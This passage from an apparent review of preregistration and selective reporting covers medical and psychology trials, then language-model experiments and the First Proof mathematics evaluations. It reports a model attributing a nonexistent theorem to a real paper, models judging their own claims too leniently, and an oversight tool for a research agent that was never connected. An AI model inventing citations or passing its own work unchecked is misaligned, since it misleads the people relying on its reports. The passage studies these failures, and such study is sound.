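The inflation halved in absolute terms but fell by only about a third relative to the drugs' real effects. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA approves the doses that do well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the disappointing results.

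The older trials also provide a test of funnel plots. Companies had left 23 of the 74 unpublished, yet *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible asymmetry in the published results for any of the 12 drugs. Researchers could identify the missing trials only because the FDA had a complete list.

Six of the newer trials never appeared in a journal. Another two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared in one article that reported a significant benefit. The article used a different method from the one planned for handling patients who dropped out. Under the planned method, the two trials combined show no significant effect (*p* = 0.27). The article did give the nonsignificant result of each trial, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

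Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but concede that lawsuits and publicity might have produced much of it anyway. They list 15 newer trials that the FDA did not judge positive, eight with a registry number and seven without. All eight with a number were published in journals, six of them accurately reported, while six of the seven without one stayed unpublished. We would expect this if registration makes a trial harder to hide. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could explain most of the contrast. The two desvenlafaxine trials with the changed analysis both had registry numbers, so registration did not prevent that kind of selection.

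### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

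Unpublished trials are unlikely to explain the drop, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier trials could measure many outcomes and then present the most successful one as the main result. They found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one, so without registration, researchers might have been able to report those trials as successes.

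The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, because registration coincided exactly with the change of period. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparison treatments are unlikely to explain the difference between them. They could not rule out that ordinary care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, or that the institute's closer involvement in designing trials had affected the results. They say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

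In the outcomes they list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a physical measure such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can usually alter such measures more easily than it can prevent heart attacks. But when these trials are excluded, the share finding a benefit still drops, from 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

Deaths provide the other check, because researchers cannot easily redefine them. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the later treatments probably improved less on the care patients already received, and registration would explain only part of the drop.

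### Positive results in registered reports

In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary articles. They found that a paper's first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

The two groups differed in more than their format. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the ordinary articles were a random sample of 152 from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis", and that Scheel's team counted partial support as support. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) made a closer match by pairing each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and counted every hypothesis. *Comparing positive rates in traditional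 articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) matched articles by journal and year in sport and exercise science, and found only ten registered reports with hypotheses in that field.

| Field | Hypotheses counted | Supported in registered reports | Supported in ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2021) | First in each paper | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology and health (2023) | All | 46% | 78% |
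| Sport science (2026) | First in each paper | 70% | 86% |
| Sport science (2026) | All | 54% | 79% |

The gap is smaller in the matched comparisons but does not disappear. The difference Tsai and colleagues found for first hypotheses could be due to chance (*p* = 0.095). The difference for all hypotheses is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but the 41 hypotheses from registered reports come from only ten papers, so they are not all independent.

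A simple calculation shows that the 96% is implausibly high. If a share *h* of the tested hypotheses is true and studies have power *P*, the expected share of significant results without any selection is

$$hP + 0.05\,(1-h)$$

If half of the hypotheses are true and power is 80%, the expected share of positive results is 42.5%, close to the rate in Scheel's registered reports. To reach 96%, studies would need an average power of 96% even if every hypothesis were true, and psychology studies often have far less power. Counting partial support as positive explains some of the gap, but selective reporting probably explains much of the rest. The argument is weaker for the 78% in O'Mahony's matched articles, which researchers could reach honestly by using large samples to test hypotheses that were already likely to be true.

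Registered reports may also attract different studies from ordinary articles. At a 2024 workshop that Bastian describes, Scheel explained that guaranteed publication benefits a researcher whose results turn out to be dull, but one with spectacular results could often do better at a prestigious journal that does not offer the format. Researchers who are confident of a striking result therefore have a reason to avoid registered reports. Others may use the format for risky hypotheses because a null result will no longer prevent publication. Either tendency would lower the share of supported hypotheses in registered reports even if ordinary articles had no reporting bias, and matching articles by journal and topic does not remove these differences.

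In 2021, Soderberg and colleagues studied quality instead, asking 353 researchers to judge 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers on 19 criteria. The researchers judged some of the criteria before they knew the results. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, the registered reports did much better on rigour and overall quality and about equally well on novelty and creativity. Half of the pairs shared a first or corresponding author or a journal, which makes the two groups more alike. But nobody assigned studies to a format at random, which makes the cause less certain, as Tim Errington, one of the study's lead authors, acknowledged in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*. The ratings also don't measure how much selective reporting the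 format prevented.

### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. The evidence for this is much weaker for ordinary preregistration than for registered reports. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports and compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.36, but the difference was not significant.

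Preregistration may still have reduced p-hacking in these studies. All 386 were published, so the comparison would miss any preregistered null results that researchers left unpublished. The team also counted results differently in the two groups, taking the first result for each planned hypothesis in preregistered studies but every result except checks and exploratory tests in unregistered ones. The second count probably included minor results that nobody had a strong reason to make significant, which would lower the positive rate in unregistered studies and could hide a real difference. The estimate is also imprecise. If the true rate in unregistered studies is 68%, the 99% confidence interval for preregistered ones runs from about 55% to 79%.

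The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216, compared with 116), and more of them based the sample size on a power calculation (55%, compared with 23%). Larger samples reduce the exaggeration of effect sizes even if results are still selected for significance. But Van den Akker and colleagues warn that researchers who choose to preregister may already be more conscientious.

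In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in randomised trials in economics and found no difference between preregistered trials and others. Trials with a full analysis plan did seem to have less of it, as PLOS Blogs reports. This fits the idea that a short registration leaves researchers enough freedom to keep trying analyses. But economists who write a full plan may also be more careful than those who register a few lines, so the comparison cannot show whether the plan itself reduced p-hacking.

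### How closely researchers follow their plans

A plan constrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the paper. Aline Claesen and colleagues made this comparison for the first 27 studies to receive a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three either followed their plans completely or reported every deviation.

| Deviation | Studies | Disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
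| Reported an analysis that was not in the plan | 14 | 3 |
| Left out the result of a planned analysis | 5 | 2 |

Some of the deviations were trivial, and correcting a mistake in the plan can improve a study. Omitting results is more serious because preregistration is supposed to prevent selective reporting, but Claesen's team could discover the omissions because the plans were public.

Clayson's team found a similar pattern in the brain-recording studies. Only 15 of the 92 published papers (16%) followed their registered plans in full, and on average the papers matched about 60% of the registered details. According to The Transmitter, Clayson thinks busy researchers neglect to report small changes, especially those they expect to make no difference, and he doesn't take the mismatches as a sign of fraud.

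Vague plans are even harder to enforce. O'Mahony cites a study by Bakker and colleagues in which readers counted the hypotheses in preregistrations, and their agreement was as low as 14%. If readers cannot agree on which predictions a plan contains, they cannot tell whether the paper left one out.

Legal requirements have also gone largely unenforced. By 2022 US authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected, according to Turner and colleagues. Many journals that require advance registration were still publishing trials registered late or not at all.

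### Objections to preregistration

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers learn little from a statistical test if the theory behind it is only loosely connected to the statistical model, and that preregistering the test does not improve the theory. Devezer and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers do not need preregistration to draw valid conclusions, even from an unplanned analysis, if they account for how they chose it.

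Chris Donkin, one of Szollosi's co-authors, raised a related objection at the 2024 workshop. He said that the size of a *p* value and "I said it beforehand" are both arbitrary reasons for choosing an analysis. Bastian replied that choosing by *p* value is not arbitrary, because it systematically favours one kind of result.

An example supports Bastian. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten independent outcomes. If they report whichever has the lowest *p* value, they have a 40% chance of announcing a significant effect. If they name one outcome beforehand, even by drawing lots, the chance falls to 5% because their choice cannot depend on the results.

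The same example also supports Devezer and colleagues. If the researchers report all ten outcomes and require *p* < 0.005 for each, the chance of a false alarm is again about 5%, even without preregistration. But readers can apply that correction only if they know there were ten outcomes, and a public plan lets them check the number instead of having to trust the researchers. None of this addresses Szollosi's point about theory, because preregistering a test doesn't improve a poor theory.

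Other objections rest on misunderstandings. Preregistration allows researchers to run exploratory analyses and depart from their plans, as long as they say which analyses they planned. The psychologist Moin Syed complained after the workshop that speakers had again claimed otherwise.

Workshop participants also raised more serious risks. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who supports preregistration, warned of "model myopia", in which researchers commit to one statistical model and never learn whether another reasonable model would have changed the answer. Simine Vazire asked whether researchers might abandon a study altogether when a journal rejects its Stage 1 plan. Abandoning a study before it has results would not inflate the published average, but it would leave the study's question unanswered.

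## Preregistered studies of language models

Machine-learning researchers tried preregistration later than psychologists. In 2020 a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, adopted the registered-report model, and a second workshop followed in 2021. In software engineering, the Mining Software Repositories conference and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* began jointly reviewing study plans in 2020. Authors then submit the finished papers to the journal.

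In 2023 Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter preregistration template for predictive modelling. Before using the test data, researchers write down their question, variables, data, measure of success and baselines. According to Lu (2026) in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Hofman and colleagues acknowledged that the template would not solve the file-drawer problem and recommended registered reports for that. Language researchers have also debated preregistration, but they have rarely used it, Zhu and Zhang (2026) observe in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*.

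The template works only if the researcher has not yet seen how the method performs on the test data. Anyone with a language model can test a method on a public benchmark in minutes.

### Running first and registering afterwards

An experiment on a language model may cost a few cents and take seconds, so its author can run it privately, register a plan that predicts the result, and then run it again. The registration date will be genuine, and readers will have no way to detect the first run. An earlier run is harder to hide in a clinical trial, because hospital records show when patients enrolled.

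John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little value for such experiments. In their view, it works for traditional studies because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro quotes this objection but argues that researchers will make more attempts if each one costs almost nothing, so readers have more need of a public commitment. She compares these experiments to meta-analyses, which are also inexpensive to repeat with different rules, yet many researchers register theirs in PROSPERO, a public database.

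Cheap experiments also help sceptics, who can rerun published ones. Vaccaro replies that shared code reproduces only the version the researchers chose to publish. It does not show which prompts and models they tried and dropped, and reviewers seldom have time to search for alternatives. She is right that cheap experiments increase the need for registration, but they also make registration harder to enforce, and her reply does not solve that problem.

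Her proposal concerns experiments that treat models as participants, for example in economic games. She considers ordinary benchmarks less open to manipulation because their questions and scoring rules are fixed. But settings such as temperature can change a reasoning score considerably, so a plan for a reasoning benchmark needs much of the same detail as a plan for one of these experiments.

### What Vaccaro's template asks for

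| Part of the plan | What the researcher states |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access |
| Settings | Temperature, seeds, and limits on tokens and time |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including any worked examples |
| Failed answers | When to retry, exclude or score refusals and unreadable replies |
| Robustness checks | Every prompt and model to be tried, with a promise to report them all |
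| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

The template also allows plans with several stages if the researcher sets the rules for moving between them in advance. For example, a researcher might plan to use harder questions in the main study if the model gets more than 90% of the pilot questions right. A researcher who worries that any single prompt is arbitrary can register a set of prompts and a rule for combining their results.

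The pilot history matters most for selective reporting. In the earlier example, a team tried 20 prompts and picked one that happened to suit its test questions. If the team registers that prompt and honestly runs it once more on the same questions, the result will still show about twice the real lead. A useful pilot history therefore also lists the questions the team used in the pilot.

Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about the pilot. She expects a public record to make lying riskier, especially if journals also ask for the raw outputs.

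Naming the exact version of a model does not guarantee that it will behave the same way each time. Zhu and Zhang planned to use a language model to judge other models' partial solutions, but only if it first passed a stability test. They sent it the same requests, byte for byte, on two days. Their plan required the two sets of rankings to agree at 0.99, but the agreement was 0.78. A later experiment found almost the same agreement within a day (0.805) as between days (0.800), so the passage of time was not the cause. The candidates in their task were nearly tied, which makes rankings unusually easy to change, so most evaluations should be more stable.

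Zhu and Zhang followed their plan, ended both campaigns at the stability tests before they could study their main question, and published the failure. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the thresholds could not be met. Researchers planning a reasoning test should likewise first measure how much scores vary between identical runs, then use that variation to set the number of runs.

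### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to stop researchers from running an experiment before registering it. Researchers develop the experiment on current models, then register the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory test uses the first eligible model released after registration, so nobody outside the company that made the model could have tried the experiment on it beforehand.

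They tested the idea on two labelling tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the right answer is 0%. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said on which day the person ate fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should be lower in calories about half the time. A researcher who wanted to report widespread AI-written reviews or a successful diet would look for a configuration that raised these percentages.

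Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They varied the wording, the temperature and whether the model judged one item or ten at a time. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries. Then they checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released.

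| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Successful hacks as a share of all valid tests | 12% | 24% |

Most of these results come from models that already existed when the researchers wrote their plan. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had worked as hacks on its predecessor, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. That agrees with the earlier results but is weak evidence by itself. Even if the seven were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 49% to 97%.

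Most of the hacks in the diary task were probably luck, which helps to explain why so many failed to carry over to the next model. As the last row of the table shows, 24% of all valid tests in this task reached the threshold. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, and 73% did. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 100 diaries would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance. Lucky results would also tend to disappear if the researcher tested the same model on new diaries.

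The peer reviews are a harder test, because some prompts misled several models. When a prompt contained ten reviews, four models labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled up to 13%. Hacks carried over 26% of the time, compared with the 12% expected by chance, but waiting for the next model still blocked most of them.

Thomas and colleagues created genuine effects by resampling the diaries so that the second day was lower in calories more often. The next model to be released detected these effects about as often as the original model did when they tested it again. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next release.

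A determined researcher could still get around the protocol. Choosing the configuration with the strongest result, or the one that had worked most often, reduced the protection somewhat, though at least 60% of hacks still failed. Registering many plans and publishing only the one that works would weaken it more. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over and the outcomes are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one of five will succeed. Thomas and colleagues reply that all preregistration has this weakness and that registries have defences against it. AsPredicted, which they used, blocks nearly identical plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) eventually makes every registered plan public.

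### When the next model is simply better

The protocol suits labelling because the correct label does not depend on the model. For example, the correct label for a review written by a person in 2020 is "human-written", whichever model is tested. A reasoning score, however, describes a particular model and may be different for the next one.

Suppose a team reports 64% for a model whose true score is 50%, because it picked the best of ten runs. The team then registers the test and waits for the next model, which scores 70%. This shows only that the next model is better, although it seems to confirm the earlier result.

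A true claim can also seem to fail when tested on a later model. Suppose that asking a model to check its work really adds 6 points to its score. A later model may check its work without being asked, so the instruction adds nothing, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the original gain was a chance result selected for reporting.

The next-model protocol is therefore a fair test of claims meant to hold across models, such as "this prompt improves mathematics scores." The team should run both the prompt and the baseline on the new model and register the difference in scores as the outcome. For a claim about one model, new questions are a better test than a new model. A team could register its model, prompt and number of runs before the next AIME competition, while the questions are still secret. The result would then not depend on leaked answers or on the method happening to suit the old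 questions. But 30 questions are too few to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points, so the team would have to combine several competitions. It would also need a model that stays available, such as one it can download.

### Plans registered minutes before the test

Three papers from September and October 2026 show how researchers now use preregistration. None is mainly about reasoning, but all three test language models or their components, and their authors faced the same temptations as researchers who study reasoning.

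In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for figures in Norwegian law, such as a tax rate on a given date. The main hypothesis was that models give outdated figures more often for rules that changed after their training data ended. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models propose hypotheses about neural network design and checked them against complete tables of results. Lu tested whether ideas from solid-state physics could help compress language models.

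| Study | Evidence for the plan's date | Time from plan to first test |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | AsPredicted, a registry | Six days, until the new model came out |
| Nicolaysen, first run | Zenodo, a public archive | 13 minutes |
| Nicolaysen, second run | Zenodo | 79 seconds |
| Yang and Shi, first of 17 stages | Digital fingerprints of the plans, with copies on OSF | 9 minutes |
| Lu, first two pilots | Dates in a public code repository | Same day |

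The short gaps are not evidence of misconduct, since a researcher who has everything ready has no reason to wait. But a timestamp proves only that the plan existed by a certain moment, not that nobody had already run the test. For Thomas and colleagues, the new model's release date proved that nobody had.

Some timestamps are also more reliable than others. On Zenodo, an outside organisation records when a file arrives. The dates in a code repository come from the author's computer, and the author can change them, so the host's record of when the files arrived is better evidence. A digital fingerprint shows that a document has not changed since the fingerprint was recorded, but it dates the document only if an outsider received the fingerprint at the time.

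Yang and Shi also offer some evidence about earlier runs. They disclose that their logs contain 1,504 sessions from before the first plan, which they describe as unrelated work and pilots on other material. A keyword search of those sessions found no earlier experiment on either of their two benchmarks. This gives readers more information than a timestamp could, though they still have to trust that the logs are complete.

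### How the authors reported deviations and failures

Nicolaysen was supposed to publish the list of models before any result. He saved the list on his own computer before the first run but published it only after he had analysed the answers. By then he had changed two entries, one of them after discarding a partial run. He reports this among 30 deviations and amendments. The first run could not really test the main hypothesis, because the only model with enough questions on both sides of its training cutoff gave unreadable answers 94% of the time.

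He wrote the second plan the next day, knowing those results, and used the same questions. Four of the eight models he analysed had already answered them. This mattered less for the main hypothesis, because four of the five models used to test it were new. In that test, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for rules that had changed after the cutoff (*p* = 0.0001).

But Nicolaysen had also registered a check on a possible flaw in this comparison. The recently changed rules had more old values on record, so a wrong guess was more likely to match one of them. When he counted only matches to the most recent old value, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to 12.7. He does not consider the hypothesis firmly supported. Without a public plan, he could have left out the check and reported only the 17.8-point difference.

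Registration gave Yang and Shi less protection because their plan contained a faulty measure. It was meant to count hypotheses that were true but surprising to a panel of other models. They asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher under some condition, and assigned the remaining probability to "lower." The panel usually expected no difference, so "lower" hypotheses looked likely and could never count as surprising. Under this measure, Claude models produced more surprising truths after reading the results of small experiments in all three registered stages, but the models had mainly shifted toward "higher" hypotheses. After an outside audit revealed the problem, Yang and Shi asked the panel about all three outcomes. The finding then failed in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and was inconclusive in the fourth. They report the verdict on every registered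 prediction, including this reversal.

Lu's study shows that a safeguard can be designed and still not work. An AI agent ran the research programme, and Lu had designed software to stop it from publishing any result that lacked an earlier plan. A later check found that the software was not connected to the project and found no evidence that it ever had been. The software would have done little good even if it had been connected. When Lu tested the part that looks for numerical claims, it found none in the paper and misread the "50K" in "50K tokens" as a temperature.

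Lu also kept a permanent list of finished studies, and 17 of the 18 on it were negative. One registered check seemed to succeed, with a correlation of 0.52 between two measurements, but the correlation fell to 0.05 once Lu excluded filler text that had contaminated the data. The list serves the same purpose for Lu's programme as the TESS archive does for survey experiments, though only people within the programme decide what goes on it.

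These papers report failures far more openly than most, but they do not show how preregistered studies in general turn out, because a researcher who registered a plan, disliked the result and published nothing would be missing from any comparison of published papers. Registering a study is also becoming as easy as running one. An AI agent drafted both of Nicolaysen's plans, which helps explain how he fit two rounds of planning and testing into two days. Registries will need to guard against people who file plans in bulk.

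### Months of review, weeks between models

A registered report would address the missing studies, but peer review often takes months, and the 20 models that Thomas and colleagues considered came out within 293 days. At that rate, if a journal took four months to approve a plan, about eight new models would appear and some of the old ones might no longer be available. Nicolaysen had to drop two Gemini models because Google no longer offered them to new users.

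A plan can allow for this by naming a rule for choosing the model, as Thomas and colleagues do, instead of the exact version that Vaccaro asks for. Reviewers would approve the questions, prompts, number of runs and analysis. The authors would then apply the rule on the day they start and report the exact version in the paper. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the authors could wait for a model that suits them.

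Among claims about reasoning, comparisons between methods suit this format best. Whether a training method beats its baseline is still worth knowing after a newer model appears, and a null result can save other teams from trying the same method. Reviewers could also insist on a strong baseline before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. For training methods, the plan could require the team to train several copies of the model and report them all, so that readers could see whether a result depended on a lucky training run.

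Exploratory work needs freedom to change direction, so it is better to register a follow-up than the exploration. Yang and Shi registered a follow-up to their main positive result. Looking back over 19 evaluations, they noticed that one procedure, which drafts 30 hypotheses and keeps ten, seemed to raise their corrected score by 1.98 per run. In a registered test with 24 new runs, the gain was 1.77, so picking the best of 19 had inflated the first estimate only a little. The result still comes from one model on one benchmark.

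Registered reports are least suited to first solutions to open problems. Nobody knows in advance which problem a model will solve, and a proof is valid whether or not anyone planned it, so waiting for reviewers would only delay the announcement. Many of these solutions also come from companies, which can publish on their own websites and gain little from a journal's promise to print their failures.

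## Evaluations run by outsiders under a fixed protocol

A registry can show when researchers filed a plan, but not what they had already tried. If somebody else holds the questions, runs the models and publishes every result, the researchers have no early runs to choose from. A group of research mathematicians moved to this arrangement in 2026 with First Proof, a series of tests with ten problems each. The problems come from mathematicians' own research, and their proofs have never appeared online, so a model cannot look them up.

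### When participants ran their own systems

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first batch of *First Proof*, ten questions with encrypted answers, and released the answers about a week later. They invited anyone to try the questions and share complete transcripts, but did not enforce rules or grade the solutions.

In the organisers' own tests, public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for all ten questions, but expert reviewers found only two correct, according to the news site The Sociable. The participants' models together solved at least six, the Harvard Mathematics Department reports.

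Nobody can say how much of that difference came from better models and how much from extra attempts or human help. OpenAI used in-house models for its entry. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a statement in which the company described "limited human supervision" and said its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Outsiders do not know how many earlier attempts there were. The organisers gave the models one attempt each, but had already written that they could probably get better answers by interacting with the models.

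### Four systems, one run each

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They accepted only models that the public could use, or harnesses built on them. They turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Each team handed over its code or prompt without seeing the problems. The organisers ran each system once, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.

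Thirty specialists then graded the solutions, which were labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Each solution had two or three referees and passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematically correct solution passed even if it copied so much without citation that a journal would have treated it as plagiarism.

| System | Main model | Solutions passed | Cost |
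|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |
| At least one of the four | | 7 of 10 | $9,116 |

At least one system solved each of seven problems, but no single system solved all seven. All four systems solved problem 7, and all but Momus solved problems 1, 2 and 9. Moonshot and ChatGPT solved problem 6, and only ProofCouncil solved problems 3 and 5. "Seven out of ten" is therefore a best-of-four score. It counts a problem as solved if any system solved it, much as pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The average system solved 4.25 problems. If four systems of that strength had succeeded independently of one another, they would together have solved about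 nine. They solved fewer because they tended to solve the same problems.

ProofCouncil's score is also open to argument. On problem 6, errors from OpenAI's servers lasted beyond the harness's time limit, so ProofCouncil produced nothing. ChatGPT solved the problem correctly, but in a separate retry. Without retries, ProofCouncil would have scored six and ChatGPT four. With a retry for both, the scores might well have been seven and five, since the organisers think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best score at "six or seven". Either rule would be fair if the organisers had set it before the run and applied it to every system.

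ProofCouncil passed problem 3 with a partial answer. The problem asks for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds, and nobody has proved the full answer. The mathematicians who set it had a proof for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a different set of values, including 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and found counterexamples for others.

Expert grading mattered because wrong solutions often looked finished. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem. Models also review their own work leniently. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a UCLA-led team's test of another harness on the same ten problems. When the AI agents in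 the harness reviewed their own intermediate claims, they rejected 3 of 831. A separate reviewer, running on the same model, then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20.

The organisers limited time but not spending. A harness calls its model many times, so one run can include a lot of trial and error. Moonshot passed the same five problems as ChatGPT at 41 times the cost, and on problem 3, ProofCouncil's single run cost $712 while ChatGPT's cost $16. The organisers published the costs and logs, so the attempts within a run are not hidden, but readers comparing scores need to look at both.

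Contributors also recorded in advance how hard they thought their problems were, so nobody could call a problem easy only after a model had solved it. Their estimates did not reliably predict which problems the systems would solve. Problem 6 had taken its authors four or five months of serious effort, yet two systems gave essentially flawless solutions. No system passed problem 8, although its authors expected an advanced graduate student to be able to solve it.

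### A penalty for wrong answers

In the third batch, in October, the organisers gave systems a reason not to guess. Referees scored the correctness of each solution from −1 to 1, and a system that declined a problem scored 0 on it. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a chance *p* of being right can expect a score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half.

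First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their models. Jiang and colleagues report how many of each system's solutions scored at least 0.5, the threshold for a correct answer.

| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
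| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |
| At least one of the five | | 10 |

Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. A company reporting its own result could have called that 60%, but the organisers counted all ten problems for every system. The number of correct answers doesn't reflect the penalty for wrong ones. MerLean got four right to Siege's three, but Siege could still have the higher average score if MerLean's other answers were badly wrong.

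First Proof (2026) announced that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one of five systems. The best single system solved nine. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. MerLean, a harness that used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness does not always improve on its model.

### Choices the organisers still make

First Proof doesn't let participants choose among runs, but its organisers still choose the problems and the systems. According to Gilbert in *First Proof, Second Proof*, they began the second batch with around 20 questions. The contributors tried their problems on models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Two problems were dropped, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because a model's search found a paper that quickly gave the answer. The models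 solved none of the ten problems that remained.

This selection lowers scores, whereas the file-drawer problem raises them. If the two discarded problems had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved both, its success rate would have been 8 out of 12 (67%) instead of 6 out of 10 (60%).

The preliminary tests may also have put Momus at a disadvantage. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems. The other three systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers could not test beforehand because OpenAI offered it only on terms that let the company keep the questions. Technical faults also affected at least four of Momus's calls, so its single pass is a poor measure of what Gemini could do.

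The choice of systems could raise or lower the scores. The organisers required a system to perform about as well as the best public models, which excluded weak ones, and a company that expects to do badly can choose not to take part. But the rule about public models also kept out some strong systems, including Aletheia, which Google built for mathematics (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*).

A batch of ten problems can separate a very strong system from a very weak one, but not much else. ProofCouncil solved 9 out of 10, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its success rate of about 56% to nearly 100%. It solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed and missed one that GPT-6 Astra solved. If a coin toss had decided each of those four problems, a split at least as uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine between batches could also be due to luck (*p* = 0.30)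 or to the change of problems.

Money is another possible source of bias. The first batch had no funding. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made unrestricted donations, and both had systems in the third batch. For the second batch, the organisers spent donations from AI companies on preparing problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, but did not pay the editorial board. Contributors agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September. Blind refereeing makes favouritism harder, though the editors who settled each verdict knew which system was which. The editors published the referees' reports, so readers can check those verdicts.

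### Hidden questions, new questions and inside access

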